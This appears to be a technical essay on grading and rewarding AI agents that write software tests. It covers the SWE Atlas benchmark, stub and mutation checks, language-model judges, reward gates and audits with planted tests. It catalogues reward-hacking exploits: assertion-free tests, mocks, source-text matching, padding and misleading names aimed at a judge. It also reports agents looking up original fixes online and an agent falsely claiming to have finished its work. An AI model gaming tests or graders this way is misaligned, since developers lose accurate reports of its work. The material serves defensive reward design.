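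The second check runs the tests on intact and then stubbed code, as described earlier, and every listed test must fail on the stub. The third check is the rubric, which averages 17.1 items per task. In one task, the agent has to test a component of k6, a load-testing tool that simulates many users at once. The component shares a fixed number of iterations among these users, so that the others do more when one is slow.

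| Kind of item | Example from the k6 task | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The tests assert the slow user's exact iteration count | yes |
| Placement | The baseline test is in the `lib/executor` directory | no |
| Project conventions | Test names follow the project's pattern | no |
| Local conventions | A test reuses an existing helper | no |

A submission must satisfy every required item. Three experts reviewed each task independently, and Raghavendra and colleagues dropped items that at least two of the experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

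The wording of a rubric item still matters, because it can be too loose or too strict. The k6 task asks for a test that checks that all configured iterations complete, but the matching rubric item only requires a check that the run returns no error, which a weak test could satisfy. The item about the slow user names the function `assert.Equal`. A judge that took this literally would reject `require.Equal`, which makes the same comparison and comes from the same library.

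### Why every listed test must fail

If only one test had to fail on the broken code, an agent could earn the reward with one good test and twenty useless ones. If every test must fail, any useless test could get the whole submission rejected. A test that still passes after the relevant code is removed either checks something else or is too weak to detect the removal.

Raghavendra and colleagues found a strong correlation between how many tests a model writes and how often it fails this check. Part of that correlation is arithmetic. If each test independently has a 95% chance of failing on the broken code, a submission with 5 tests passes the check 77% of the time, and one with 20 tests passes only 36% of the time. The correlation would appear even if a model's twentieth test were as good as its first, so it doesn't prove that models that write more tests write worse ones.

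The rule, like *Ockhamareto*'s conciseness bonus, counts test functions rather than assertions, so an agent can hide pointless checks in the same function as a good check.

Some good tests also pass on the broken version. If that version does nothing, it will pass a test that asserts only that something stays unchanged. Yet models often miss rubric items because they rarely test what a function should leave alone or should not do. To satisfy both the rubric and the broken-version check, an agent has to put such an assertion in the same test as one that the broken version fails.

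### What the stub check lets through

The task authors write the stubs by hand. A stub either returns a fixed value such as `true` or throws an error. Raghavendra and colleagues call the check a "coarse necessary signal", since it doesn't use the small faults of ordinary mutation testing. They also count both a failure and an error as detection, so the result depends heavily on the kind of stub. For `fee`, the rules work out like this:

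| Submission | Stub returns 0 | Stub raises an error |
|---|---|---|
| `fee(60) == 0`, `fee(10) == 5` and `fee(50) == 0` as three tests | rejected | accepted |
| The same three assertions in one test | accepted | accepted |
| A test that calls `fee(60)` and asserts nothing | rejected | accepted |
| `fee(60) is not None` | rejected | accepted |
| `fee` mocked to return 0 | rejected | rejected |

If the stub raises an error, a test can pass the check just by calling the function. If the stub returns 0, the careful suite fails the check because two of its three expected values happen to be 0.

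The table is inferred from the published rules, not from running the harness. Raghavendra and colleagues have released the tasks, so anyone who wants to reuse the check can confirm it by submitting a test that calls the function without asserting anything, on a task whose stub throws an error. In the full benchmark, such a test should still fail the rubric.

Deleting the function would be worse than stubbing it, because the failed import would make every test in the file fail, even one that contains only `assert True`. In a compiled language, one missing function can stop a whole package from building.

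Using two stubs that return different values, as the check for pseudo-tested methods does, would fix most of this. If each test has to fail on at least one of `return 0` and `return 1`, all three careful tests qualify and the tests in the last three rows of the table don't.

### Missing tests and weak assertions

In the May 2026 paper, all eight models on a common agent framework passed the stub check about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they passed the required rubric items. Their pass rates on comprehensiveness ranged from 33% for MiniMax M2.5 to 62% for Claude Opus 4.7. Every model scored between 78% and 85% on project conventions, so even the weakest usually wrote tests in the project's style.

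Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, has published two different accounts of the main problem. In the company blog post *SWE Atlas is Complete*, Siegel (2026) calls weak assertions the "biggest failure mode". On the leaderboard page, Raghavendra and colleagues instead say the main problem is missed rubric items, where the agent never wrote a test the task required.

The pass rates support the leaderboard page, since the rubric rejects more submissions than the stub check does. The other claim probably comes from the smaller group of submissions that fail the stub check, where weak assertions recur. Even in that group, weak assertions aren't the only cause of failure, because the leaderboard page also mentions tests of unrelated behaviour. The order matters for reward design because stronger assertions won't help with a scenario that the agent never tested.

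Scores have risen considerably since then. On the leaderboard as of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 resolves 67.04% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 62.22% and GPT-6 Astra 50.74%. Seven entries now exceed 45%, although the page's introduction still lists top models as below that. The margins of error are between five and six points, so the order of the top two isn't certain.

Comparisons with older entries also need care, because in July 2026 Raghavendra and colleagues changed the dataset and doubled the number of steps that newer models get in one of the agent frameworks. GPT-5.4's score with Codex is still the 44.36% from the May paper, so they evidently didn't rerun it. They also scored refusals as zero, which lowered Claude Fable 5's result because some harmless tasks triggered its security filters.

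### When the model grader is wrong

Raghavendra and colleagues compared their language-model judges with human judges on 200 rubric decisions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.88, GPT-5 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.78. In a separate test, Opus 4.5 graded 30 responses five times each and gave the same answer every time on 99.2% of items.

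These are good results, but they provide little evidence about test-writing in particular. The 200 decisions also covered questions about codebases and refactoring, and the repeated grading used only the questions about codebases. Agreement with people is also limited evidence of accuracy, since a person who only reads a test can miss the same bug as the model.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, showed how much a judge can miss by reading alone. He first audited the tests that come with training tasks, and on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a model wrote an incorrect repair that passed them. He then tried to strengthen the tests for 11 tasks with low quality scores. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests to catch the incorrect repairs, and a model judge read each test three times and voted on whether it would work.

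The judge approved enough tests to count 10 of the 11 tasks as fixed. Rajan then ran eight of the approved tests. One worked, one couldn't be loaded by the test runner, and six failed on the reference solution, so they would have rejected correct code. One of the six expected a Django function to turn HTML codes back into ordinary characters, but the function does the opposite. Another passed the same named argument twice, which raises an error in Python. In Rajan's account, the judge correctly identified what each test was meant to check but missed that it couldn't run or had its expectation backwards.

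He then added a gate that runs every new test on the reference solution before the judge reads it. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed.

| Procedure | Tasks counted as fixed |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10 of 11 |
| Gate and judge, no second attempt | 3 of 11 |
| Gate and judge, with new attempts after a failure | 9 of 11 |

Most of the improvement came from making new attempts, since a plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt that asked for a different approach.

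The 61.9% is an error rate for the model that wrote the tests. It doesn't measure the judge's errors, because the judge never read the tests that the gate removed. The direct evidence against the judge is the sample of eight. Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model, and current models should make fewer of these mistakes. The middle row of the table is the least reliable. Rajan calculated it afterwards from the first run and says the gate dropped 65 of 105 tests there too, although that run produced only 87 tests.

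Even the final 9 of 11 depends partly on the judge's opinion, because the gate runs a test on the reference solution but the judge still decides whether the test would catch the incorrect repair. Rajan already had the incorrect repairs and could have found out by running the tests on them.

*SWE Atlas* avoids the worst of this problem because its tests have to pass on the intact code whatever the judge thinks of them.

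### From an evaluation to a training reward

Occasional errors by the judge change an evaluation's average score only a little, but an agent in training can learn to exploit them. The published agreement figures come from submissions that nobody had optimised against the judge, so they don't show how reliable it would be when an agent is trained against it.

Take this test:

```python
def test_order_of_exactly_50_ships_free():
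    # An order of 50 must cost nothing to deliver.
    charge = fee(50)
    assert charge is not None
```

A careful judge should see that the assertion doesn't check the fee, but a less careful one might pass the test because its name and comment match the rubric item. Suppose that happens in a group of four rollouts, where the careful suite and this test each earn 1 and the other two earn 0. The careful suite and this test then both get an advantage of +0.5, so training reinforces the misleading name along with the careful work. A stub that raises an error wouldn't expose the test, because the call to `fee` would fail on it. With the two stubs that return 0 and 1, the test earns 0 and its advantage falls to −0.25.

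Before the judge reads the tests, the grader can also strip their comments and give them neutral names. The judge loses some useful context, but this removes the easiest way to influence its answer. Stripping the comments would also remove any request for a pass written to the judge.

This is a constructed example. *SWE Atlas* evaluates agents without training them, and Rajan didn't train any either, so neither shows how often an agent would learn such tricks. Raghavendra and colleagues warn that future models may overfit to the vocabulary of the rubrics, and they ask developers to keep the benchmark as a held-out measure.

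Weighting all rubric items equally can also reward tests that don't check the required behaviour. The published k6 rubric has 14 items, of which 5 are required and 9 concern placement and conventions. If the reward were the share of items satisfied, tests with the right names in the right directory could earn up to 64% without checking any required behaviour. Style items are fine for reporting, but they should add little to the training reward, especially when models already do well on them.

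Requiring every mandatory item, as the benchmark does, gives a weak agent little to learn from. If an agent satisfies each of ten items 70% of the time, independently, it satisfies all ten in fewer than 3% of attempts. All the rollouts in a group of eight would then score zero about 80% of the time. Rewarding the share of mandatory items satisfied would give a more useful signal, provided the tests have already passed the checks on intact and stubbed code.

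Experts wrote the rubrics for 90 tasks by hand, but a training set may need thousands. If a model writes them instead, its mistakes about the task become part of the reward. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend using the same version of the judge when comparing scores. This matters even more in training, because changing the judge partway through would change the reward for the same test.

### Agents that look up the answer

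The projects in *SWE Atlas* are public, so the developers' own tests are often available online. The task creators removed the git history, but the agents had internet access. In the May 2026 paper, Raghavendra and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex had searched GitHub's file server in 4 of 210 trials, all of which failed. They also compared successful test submissions with the reference solutions and found that, on average, only 8% to 11% of the added lines were the same, which suggests that those agents hadn't copied.

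By July, this had become a bigger problem because newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started to look up the original fixes with `curl` and git. When the local history didn't help, they sometimes read source files from packages. Raghavendra and colleagues changed the dataset to prevent this, but they don't report how many trials were affected.

None of the checks on test quality will catch an agent that copies the developers' test, because that test may well be excellent. The agent would be rewarded for a good test it hadn't written, and training would make it more likely to search for the answer. Comparing the test's text with the reference catches only direct copies. Anyone who trains on public repositories should therefore delete later commits, turn off internet access, remove installed copies of the project that contain the answer, and search the agent's commands for attempts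 to find it elsewhere.

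## Choosing a combination of checks and testing it before training

No check is enough by itself, so a designer has to know which checks catch the exploits that others miss. The table shows how each check, used alone, affects each exploit. "Stops" means the exploit earns nothing, "partly" means some versions of it get through, and "pays" means the check makes no difference. T marks evidence from a model in training, and O marks evidence from agents' ordinary output. Cells without a letter are based on constructed examples or designers' arguments. The fail-to-pass and mutation columns assume that the tests must also pass on the reference, and the mutation column counts any failing run as a kill.

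| Exploit | Pass on reference | Coverage | Static filter | Fail-to-pass | Mutation | Other correct programs | Rubric grader | Clean checkout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assertion | pays | pays | stops (T) | stops | partly (T) | pays | partly | pays |
| Self-comparison | pays | pays | partly | stops | partly | pays | partly | pays |
| Full mock | pays | partly | partly | stops | stops | pays | partly | pays |
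| Partial mock | pays | partly | partly | partly | partly | pays | partly | pays |
| Source-text match | pays | partly | partly | pays | pays | partly | partly | pays |
| Wrong-reason failure | partly (O) | pays (O) | pays | partly (O) | partly (T) | partly | partly (O) | partly |
| Padding | pays | pays | pays | pays | pays (T) | pays | pays (T) | pays |
| Edited code | pays | pays | pays | partly | pays | partly | partly | stops |

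Only nine of the 64 cells have a letter, and no single check stops partial mocks, source-text matches, wrong-reason failures or padding.

Checking tests against other correct programs rewards empty tests, because it only penalizes tests for rejecting correct programs, and a test that never fails rejects nothing. This check is useful only alongside a signal that requires tests to fail on something.

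Mutation scoring is stricter with a fully mocked test than with an empty one. The empty test runs the real code, so it gets credit whenever a mutant crashes, while the mocked test never runs the mutant and so gets no credit.

Fail-to-pass rewards tests that match source text, even when the agent can't guess how the developers will write the repair. If the buggy `fee` contains `total > 50`, the agent can assert that this text is absent from the file. The test fails before the repair and passes after it. It accepts any repair that rewrites the line, correct or not, so running it on incorrect repairs will expose it, but running it on other correct programs won't.

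The T for padding under a rubric grader comes from a finding about front-end code. In *The Verification Horizon*, models trained against judges that read code and screenshots learned to write longer and longer CSS and JavaScript to raise their scores. A judge of test suites could have the same weakness.

A clean checkout stops only one exploit, apart from tests that overwrite files while they run, but the other scores mean little without it. The earlier figures for `fee` show this. The last column subtracts the share of correct versions that a suite rejects.

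| Submission | Coverage | Fail-to-pass | Mutation score | After the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assertion | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-comparison | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `fee` mocked to return 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search for `total >= 50` | 0% | 1 | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| One-line `fee`, scored on the agent's copy | 100% | – | 1.0 | – |
| Same test, scored on the original | 67% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
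| First suite | 100% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First suite plus text search | 100% | 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Second suite | 100% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the last column puts the second suite alone at the top.

### Gates and weighted sums

Adding up the signals, the obvious way to combine them, can reward a test that checks nothing. Suppose a reward gives 0.3 for passing on the reference, 0.3 for full coverage and 0.4 times the mutation score. The test without assertions earns 0.6, the first suite 0.84 and the second suite 1.0. If one wrong expected value reduces the reward to zero, attempting the second suite earns more on average than submitting the test without assertions only when the agent gets every value right more than 60% of the time.

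Smaller weights on the easy terms help less than they seem to if training divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, as Zhu and colleagues do in MIST-RL. When seven rollouts earn 0 and an empty test earns 0.05, the empty test gets the same advantage that a perfect suite would get for earning 1 in its place.

A hard gate sets the reward to zero unless a condition holds. For example, the gate can require a suite to pass on the reference and kill at least one mutant through a failed assertion before it receives its mutation score. An empty test then receives zero reward because it has no assertion to fail.

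*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions with a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of the answer's correctness, a bonus for using the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. By about step 1,000 the training score was around 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied the extra terms by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer and grows with correctness, and reports that this stopped the reward hacking.

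The pattern is convincing, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Verma also reports that two evaluations of one later version of the agent, on 500 questions per dataset, gave 30.8% and 23.1%. The gap between them is about as large as the fall.

The same multiplication works for extras such as a bonus for short or readable tests. If the bonus is multiplied by the mutation score, a suite that detects nothing earns no bonus. A gate can also be too strict, and Verma warns that if almost no suite passes it, the model has nothing to learn from. Requiring one kill is therefore better than requiring every kill, and the mutation score can then distinguish between the suites that pass.

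A language-model judge is safer when it can only reject passing results than when it can award points. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that reviews only rollouts that have passed the automated checks. The judge can veto a pass. An agent that fools it keeps the score its tests earned when they were run, but gains no extra points.

The order of hard gates doesn't affect the reward, so the ones that take the least compute should come first. With eight suites and 100 mutants, if three suites fail on the reference and two more pass on both replaced bodies, only three need mutation runs, and the total drops from about 800 runs to about 320. A handful of correct programs should also come before the mutants, and the judge should come last. Reducing test runs matters because they took up most of the 18 hours that *Ockhamareto* needed to train its 4-billion-parameter model on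 eight A100 processors.

### What a crash should cost

A crash can come from the agent's test, the code under test or the grader's infrastructure, and published systems handle crashes differently. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents on long interactive tasks, separates crashes that the agent caused from infrastructure faults. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write code and another to write tests, retries failed runs before abandoning them.

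| System | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIST-RL, Zhu and colleagues | A test fails to compile or run | penalty, and the suite ends there |
| *Ockhamareto* | The suite fails to run | 0 |
| *Explore More, Drift Less* | The agent's code crashes or never finishes | 0 |
| *Explore More, Drift Less* | The infrastructure fails | rollout removed |
| ExecCritic, Tao and colleagues | A run on another repair has an operational error | rollout removed |
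| *Code-A1* | The sandbox still doesn't respond after five attempts | 0 |
| LEGO-RL, Du and colleagues | The repository doesn't build | reported as a setup failure, not as 0 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | The judge still doesn't answer after retries | rollout fails |

Giving a rollout a zero for an infrastructure fault distorts the advantages of its whole group. Suppose four rollouts are equally good, but one loses its sandbox. The rewards are then 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the rollout that lost its sandbox gets an advantage of −0.75 and the others get +0.25. *Explore More, Drift Less* therefore removes such rollouts before calculating advantages, which gives the other three advantages of zero. Calculating advantages first and then blocking only the faulty rollout's update would still leave the others with +0.25.

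*Code-A1* gives a reward of zero after a fault, on the assumption that every sample in the group will get the same zero and all the advantages will therefore be zero. This works only if the fault affects the whole group. Beam's rule prevents an unreviewed pass from earning reward, but it also penalizes good work when the judge is down. Removing the affected rollout would avoid both problems.

But if rollouts are removed when the grader crashes, an agent can avoid a bad score by crashing it. Crashes the agent causes should therefore count as failures, but *Explore More, Drift Less* states that there is no known exact way to distinguish them from other crashes when the agent runs arbitrary code. A reasonable rule is to rerun the test on a fresh machine, use the second result if the rerun finishes, and score 0 if it crashes again in the same way.

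Faults that raise no error are worse. In Otterson's comparison of two models, a limit on output length silently cut off the wordier model's replies. The first analysis found a difference between the models (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶), but almost all of that difference came from the cut-off replies. The same fault in a training run would lower the scores of long test files, and the agent would appear to be learning to write concisely.

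### Recommended combinations for three situations

When a task comes with a known bug and its fix, the grader should run the tests three times on clean checkouts of each version, requiring a clean failure every time on the buggy version and a pass every time on the fixed one. It can then grade the tests on other correct and incorrect repairs, and give no reward to a test that rejects most of the correct ones. If an issue has no incorrect repairs, the grader can use faulty variants of the fix instead. This combination needs no syntax filter, but the agent must not be able to find the fix. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes pilot agents that searched for the fix in the git history and the project's online copies. Its strictest policy strips remotes, other branches, tags, reflogs and unreachable objects from the agent's copy.

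With a trusted reference but no known bug, mutation score should do most of the work:

1. The tests pass twice on a clean checkout of the reference.
2. Each test fails on at least one replaced body of a function named in the task.
3. The suite earns its mutation score, with faults planted in every function whose behaviour the task concerns. Only failed assertions count, and the grader has already removed mutants that crash on ordinary calls.
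4. The grader subtracts the share of independently written correct versions that the suite rejects.
5. Tests that kill nothing new cost a little, and a judge may veto suites that skip a scenario the task requires.

A reference should be called "trusted" only if someone has compared it with the specification. Rajan compared repairs from a public training set with the official fixes by running both. In 15 of the harmless differences he found, the agent's repair followed the issue more closely than the official fix.

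Without a trusted reference, a mutation reward is a bad choice because it can reward tests that preserve bugs. It's better to create a reference first by having several models each write the function from the specification alone, then comparing the outputs of their versions on many inputs. Versions that agree can be candidate references, though a person should still check a sample because the models may share a mistake. If that isn't practical, the grader can still execute the tests and reject any that don't run or don't depend on the code. The remaining tests are probably better used as reviewed examples for supervised training than as a source of reward. Most of the model-written tests that Rajan ran on correct code failed, and without a reference nothing would have removed them.

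### Auditing the reward with planted tests

Before training, the reward should face tests whose quality is already known.

1. Choose a sample of tasks and write one degenerate test of each kind for each task. Add good tests of several styles, including some with assertions in helpers, legitimate mocks and checks that a call doesn't crash.
2. Confirm the labels by running every test on the reference and on faults that the reward doesn't use.
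3. Score all of them with the complete grader, including the sandbox.
4. Count how many of each kind it accepts, fix the gaps and repeat with new tests on other tasks.

The second step matters because labels can be wrong. In Rajan's audit, 14 tasks looked vulnerable to incorrect repairs, but for three of them, the passing repairs labeled incorrect were actually the correct fix. That leaves 11 verified cases out of 49 tasks (22.4%). Running the tests is also safer than relying on a judge's opinion. Even after Rajan removed tests that failed on the correct code, the judge was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases where it said a test would catch an incorrect repair and running the test could check this.

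The sample should also include an empty submission and the developers' own tests. On 2.5% of the tasks that Du and colleagues used, the grader applied the reference repair itself, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work. An empty submission would reveal a fault like this immediately by earning a full score.

This example audit uses invented numbers and covers 20 functions. Each function has five good tests and one degenerate test of each of the eight kinds. The grader accepts a test if it earns at least half the average reward of the good tests for the same function. It accepts a padded suite if the suite earns as much as it would without the padding.

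| Planted tests | Number | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assertion | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-comparison | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Full mock | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial mock | 20 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Source-text match | 20 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong-reason failure | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Padding | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited code | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All degenerate tests | 160 | 66 | 11 | 6 |
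| Good tests | 100 | 96 | 72 | 93 |

The first version uses the mutation score on a clean checkout as the reward and counts any failing run as a killed mutant. For five functions, it accepts an empty test because enough mutants crash.

The second version counts only failed assertions and penalizes redundant tests. It also bans test files that mock project code, open a file or have no assertion inside the test function. It accepts far fewer degenerate tests, but it rejects 24 more good ones. Nine of those keep their assertions in helpers, eight use a legitimate mock and seven read an example file.

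The third version checks behaviour instead of using the bans. It replaces function bodies, permits only listed mocks for each function, penalises tests that reject correct programs, and removes mutants that crash on ordinary calls. It accepts one more partial mock than the second version but rejects only seven good tests.

Suppose only 20% of the agent's attempts on hard tasks are good and nothing else earns reward. The chance that a group of eight attempts earns no reward is then 18% with the first version, 29% with the second and 19% with the third. The second version therefore wastes over 50% more groups than the first. It also teaches the agent to avoid helpers and example files, even though developers may want them. An overall acceptance rate doesn't show which styles of good test are being rejected, so the audit should also report the acceptance rate for each style.

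A zero in the table doesn't prove that an exploit is impossible. If the grader accepts none of 20 planted tests, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Planted tests also cover only exploits that somebody has thought of, so the last round should let a strong model try to earn reward with useless tests. When Rajan replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the share of tasks found vulnerable rose from 22.4% to an average of 57.8% over three runs. Running the attacks and checking them cost about $14 in model calls.

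### What to watch during training

The most important measurement, which the reward doesn't include, is how many faults the agent's tests detect on held-out tasks. These faults should come from a different source than the training faults, such as real bugs if training uses planted ones. The held-out set also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. For an accuracy near one-half, Verma calculates a 95% margin of error of about ±16 points with 36 examples and ±4.4 points with 500.

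| Measurement | Reason to look at the rollouts |
|---|---|
| Held-out fault detection | flat or falling while the reward rises |
| Assertions per test | close to zero, or rising with no more faults detected |
| Mocks per test | more of them replace the project's own code |
| Test length | rising with no more faults detected |
| Kills by crash | a growing share of all kills |
| Vetoes, removed rollouts and edits outside the test files | rising |

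These counts are hard to interpret without a measure of fault detection. The sharp rise in assertions in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* was a good sign because the tests also rejected more incorrect repairs. If they had not, the same rise would have suggested that the agent was adding assertions just to collect a bonus.

It also helps to compare the rewards of rollouts with and without a given habit. *The Verification Horizon* did this for agents that repair code. Overfitting to visible tests appeared in 30% of attempts, and 51.6% of those passed, compared with 60% overall. Retrieving an existing solution appeared in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed. Habits that raise the reward are more worrying, even when they are rare, because training will tend to spread them.

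The checks have to run often. *CoHARL* (2026) mentions a pilot that trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on a mixture of test results and a judge's scores. The rate at which the agent falsely claimed to have finished its work rose from 31% to 78% within ten steps. A daily review could easily have missed this increase, though one pilot can't show that the mixture caused it.

### Why the checks have to change

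*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. A check only approximates what developers want, and training rewards the model for exploiting the difference. According to the paper, checks should be scalable, faithful to what people want and hard to exploit, but most methods manage only two of the three. Running tests scales well and is fairly hard to exploit, but it captures little of what people want. A model judge captures more but is easier to exploit. Expert review is faithful and hard to exploit, but there are too few experts to use it at scale.

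Its main evidence comes from a monitor that reads the agent's whole trajectory during training and penalizes suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original fix. Periodically, another agent reviews recent attempts for new tricks and adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. The figures are averages over three code-repair benchmarks.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
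| Passed, no suspicious behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with suspicious behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row, the sum of the other two, shows why the pass rate alone is a poor guide. Anyone who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. During that run, the pass rate could rise even as the share of clean passes fell sharply.

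The experiment used the same monitor to penalize the agent and to classify passes as clean, so some of the improvement could come from tricks that the monitor didn't recognise. Its only comparison was with no monitor, so it doesn't show how much the regular updates contributed. The general claim may be too strong for test-writing, where some loopholes can be closed permanently. For example, if the grader restores the original `fee`, even a more capable agent gains nothing by deleting one of its branches.

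Source-text matches, partial mocks and misleading test names each have many variants. When a variant turns up during training, it should be added to the planted tests, and the revised reward should go through the whole audit again before training resumes. Rewards from before and after the change won't be comparable, so the held-out tasks and faults should stay the same throughout.
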